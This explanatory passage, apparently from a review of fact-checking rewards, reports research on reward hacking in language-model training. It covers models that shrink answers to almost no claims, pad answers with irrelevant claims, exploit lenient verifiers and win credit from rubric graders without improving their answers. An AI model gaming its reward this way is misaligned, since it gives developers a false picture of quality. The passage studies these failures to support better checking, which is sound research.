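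One method, whose reward was based on short reference answers rather than a claim checker, taught the model to give extremely short answers. On requests for biographies, the model's responses contained 0.6 claims on average, down from 27.6 before training. A score that counted only the share of supported claims would still have ranked this method first among all those compared.

The evidence for padding is weaker. The S ÷ (1 + T) reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained such claims. But the share was at least as high for the other methods that produced long answers, so this training run does not show that the reward caused the padding.

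The checker's errors also affect what the solver learns. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on its verdicts would therefore penalise many correct claims, especially those for which the search found no evidence. The solver could learn to avoid less familiar facts as a result.

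Accepting bad claims carries a different risk, because training can make them more common. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied this with tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against deliberately weakened verifiers, and the exact verifier also scored every response. Training with one lenient verifier gave worse true results than training with the exact verifier in every repetition, and the model exploited a second lenient verifier even more.

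A more accurate checker reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with two graders, both models that scored responses against lists of criteria. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. According to the panel, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked after 200 steps, while the other was still improving when training ended. Even with the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. A developer therefore needs a separate checker, and preferably some human labels, to tell whether training has improved the responses or only the score.

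Rao and colleagues use their Verifier to check traces, not to train the Solver. Because the Verifier exempts partly supported claims, training the Solver against it would reward adding unsupported details to supported statements.
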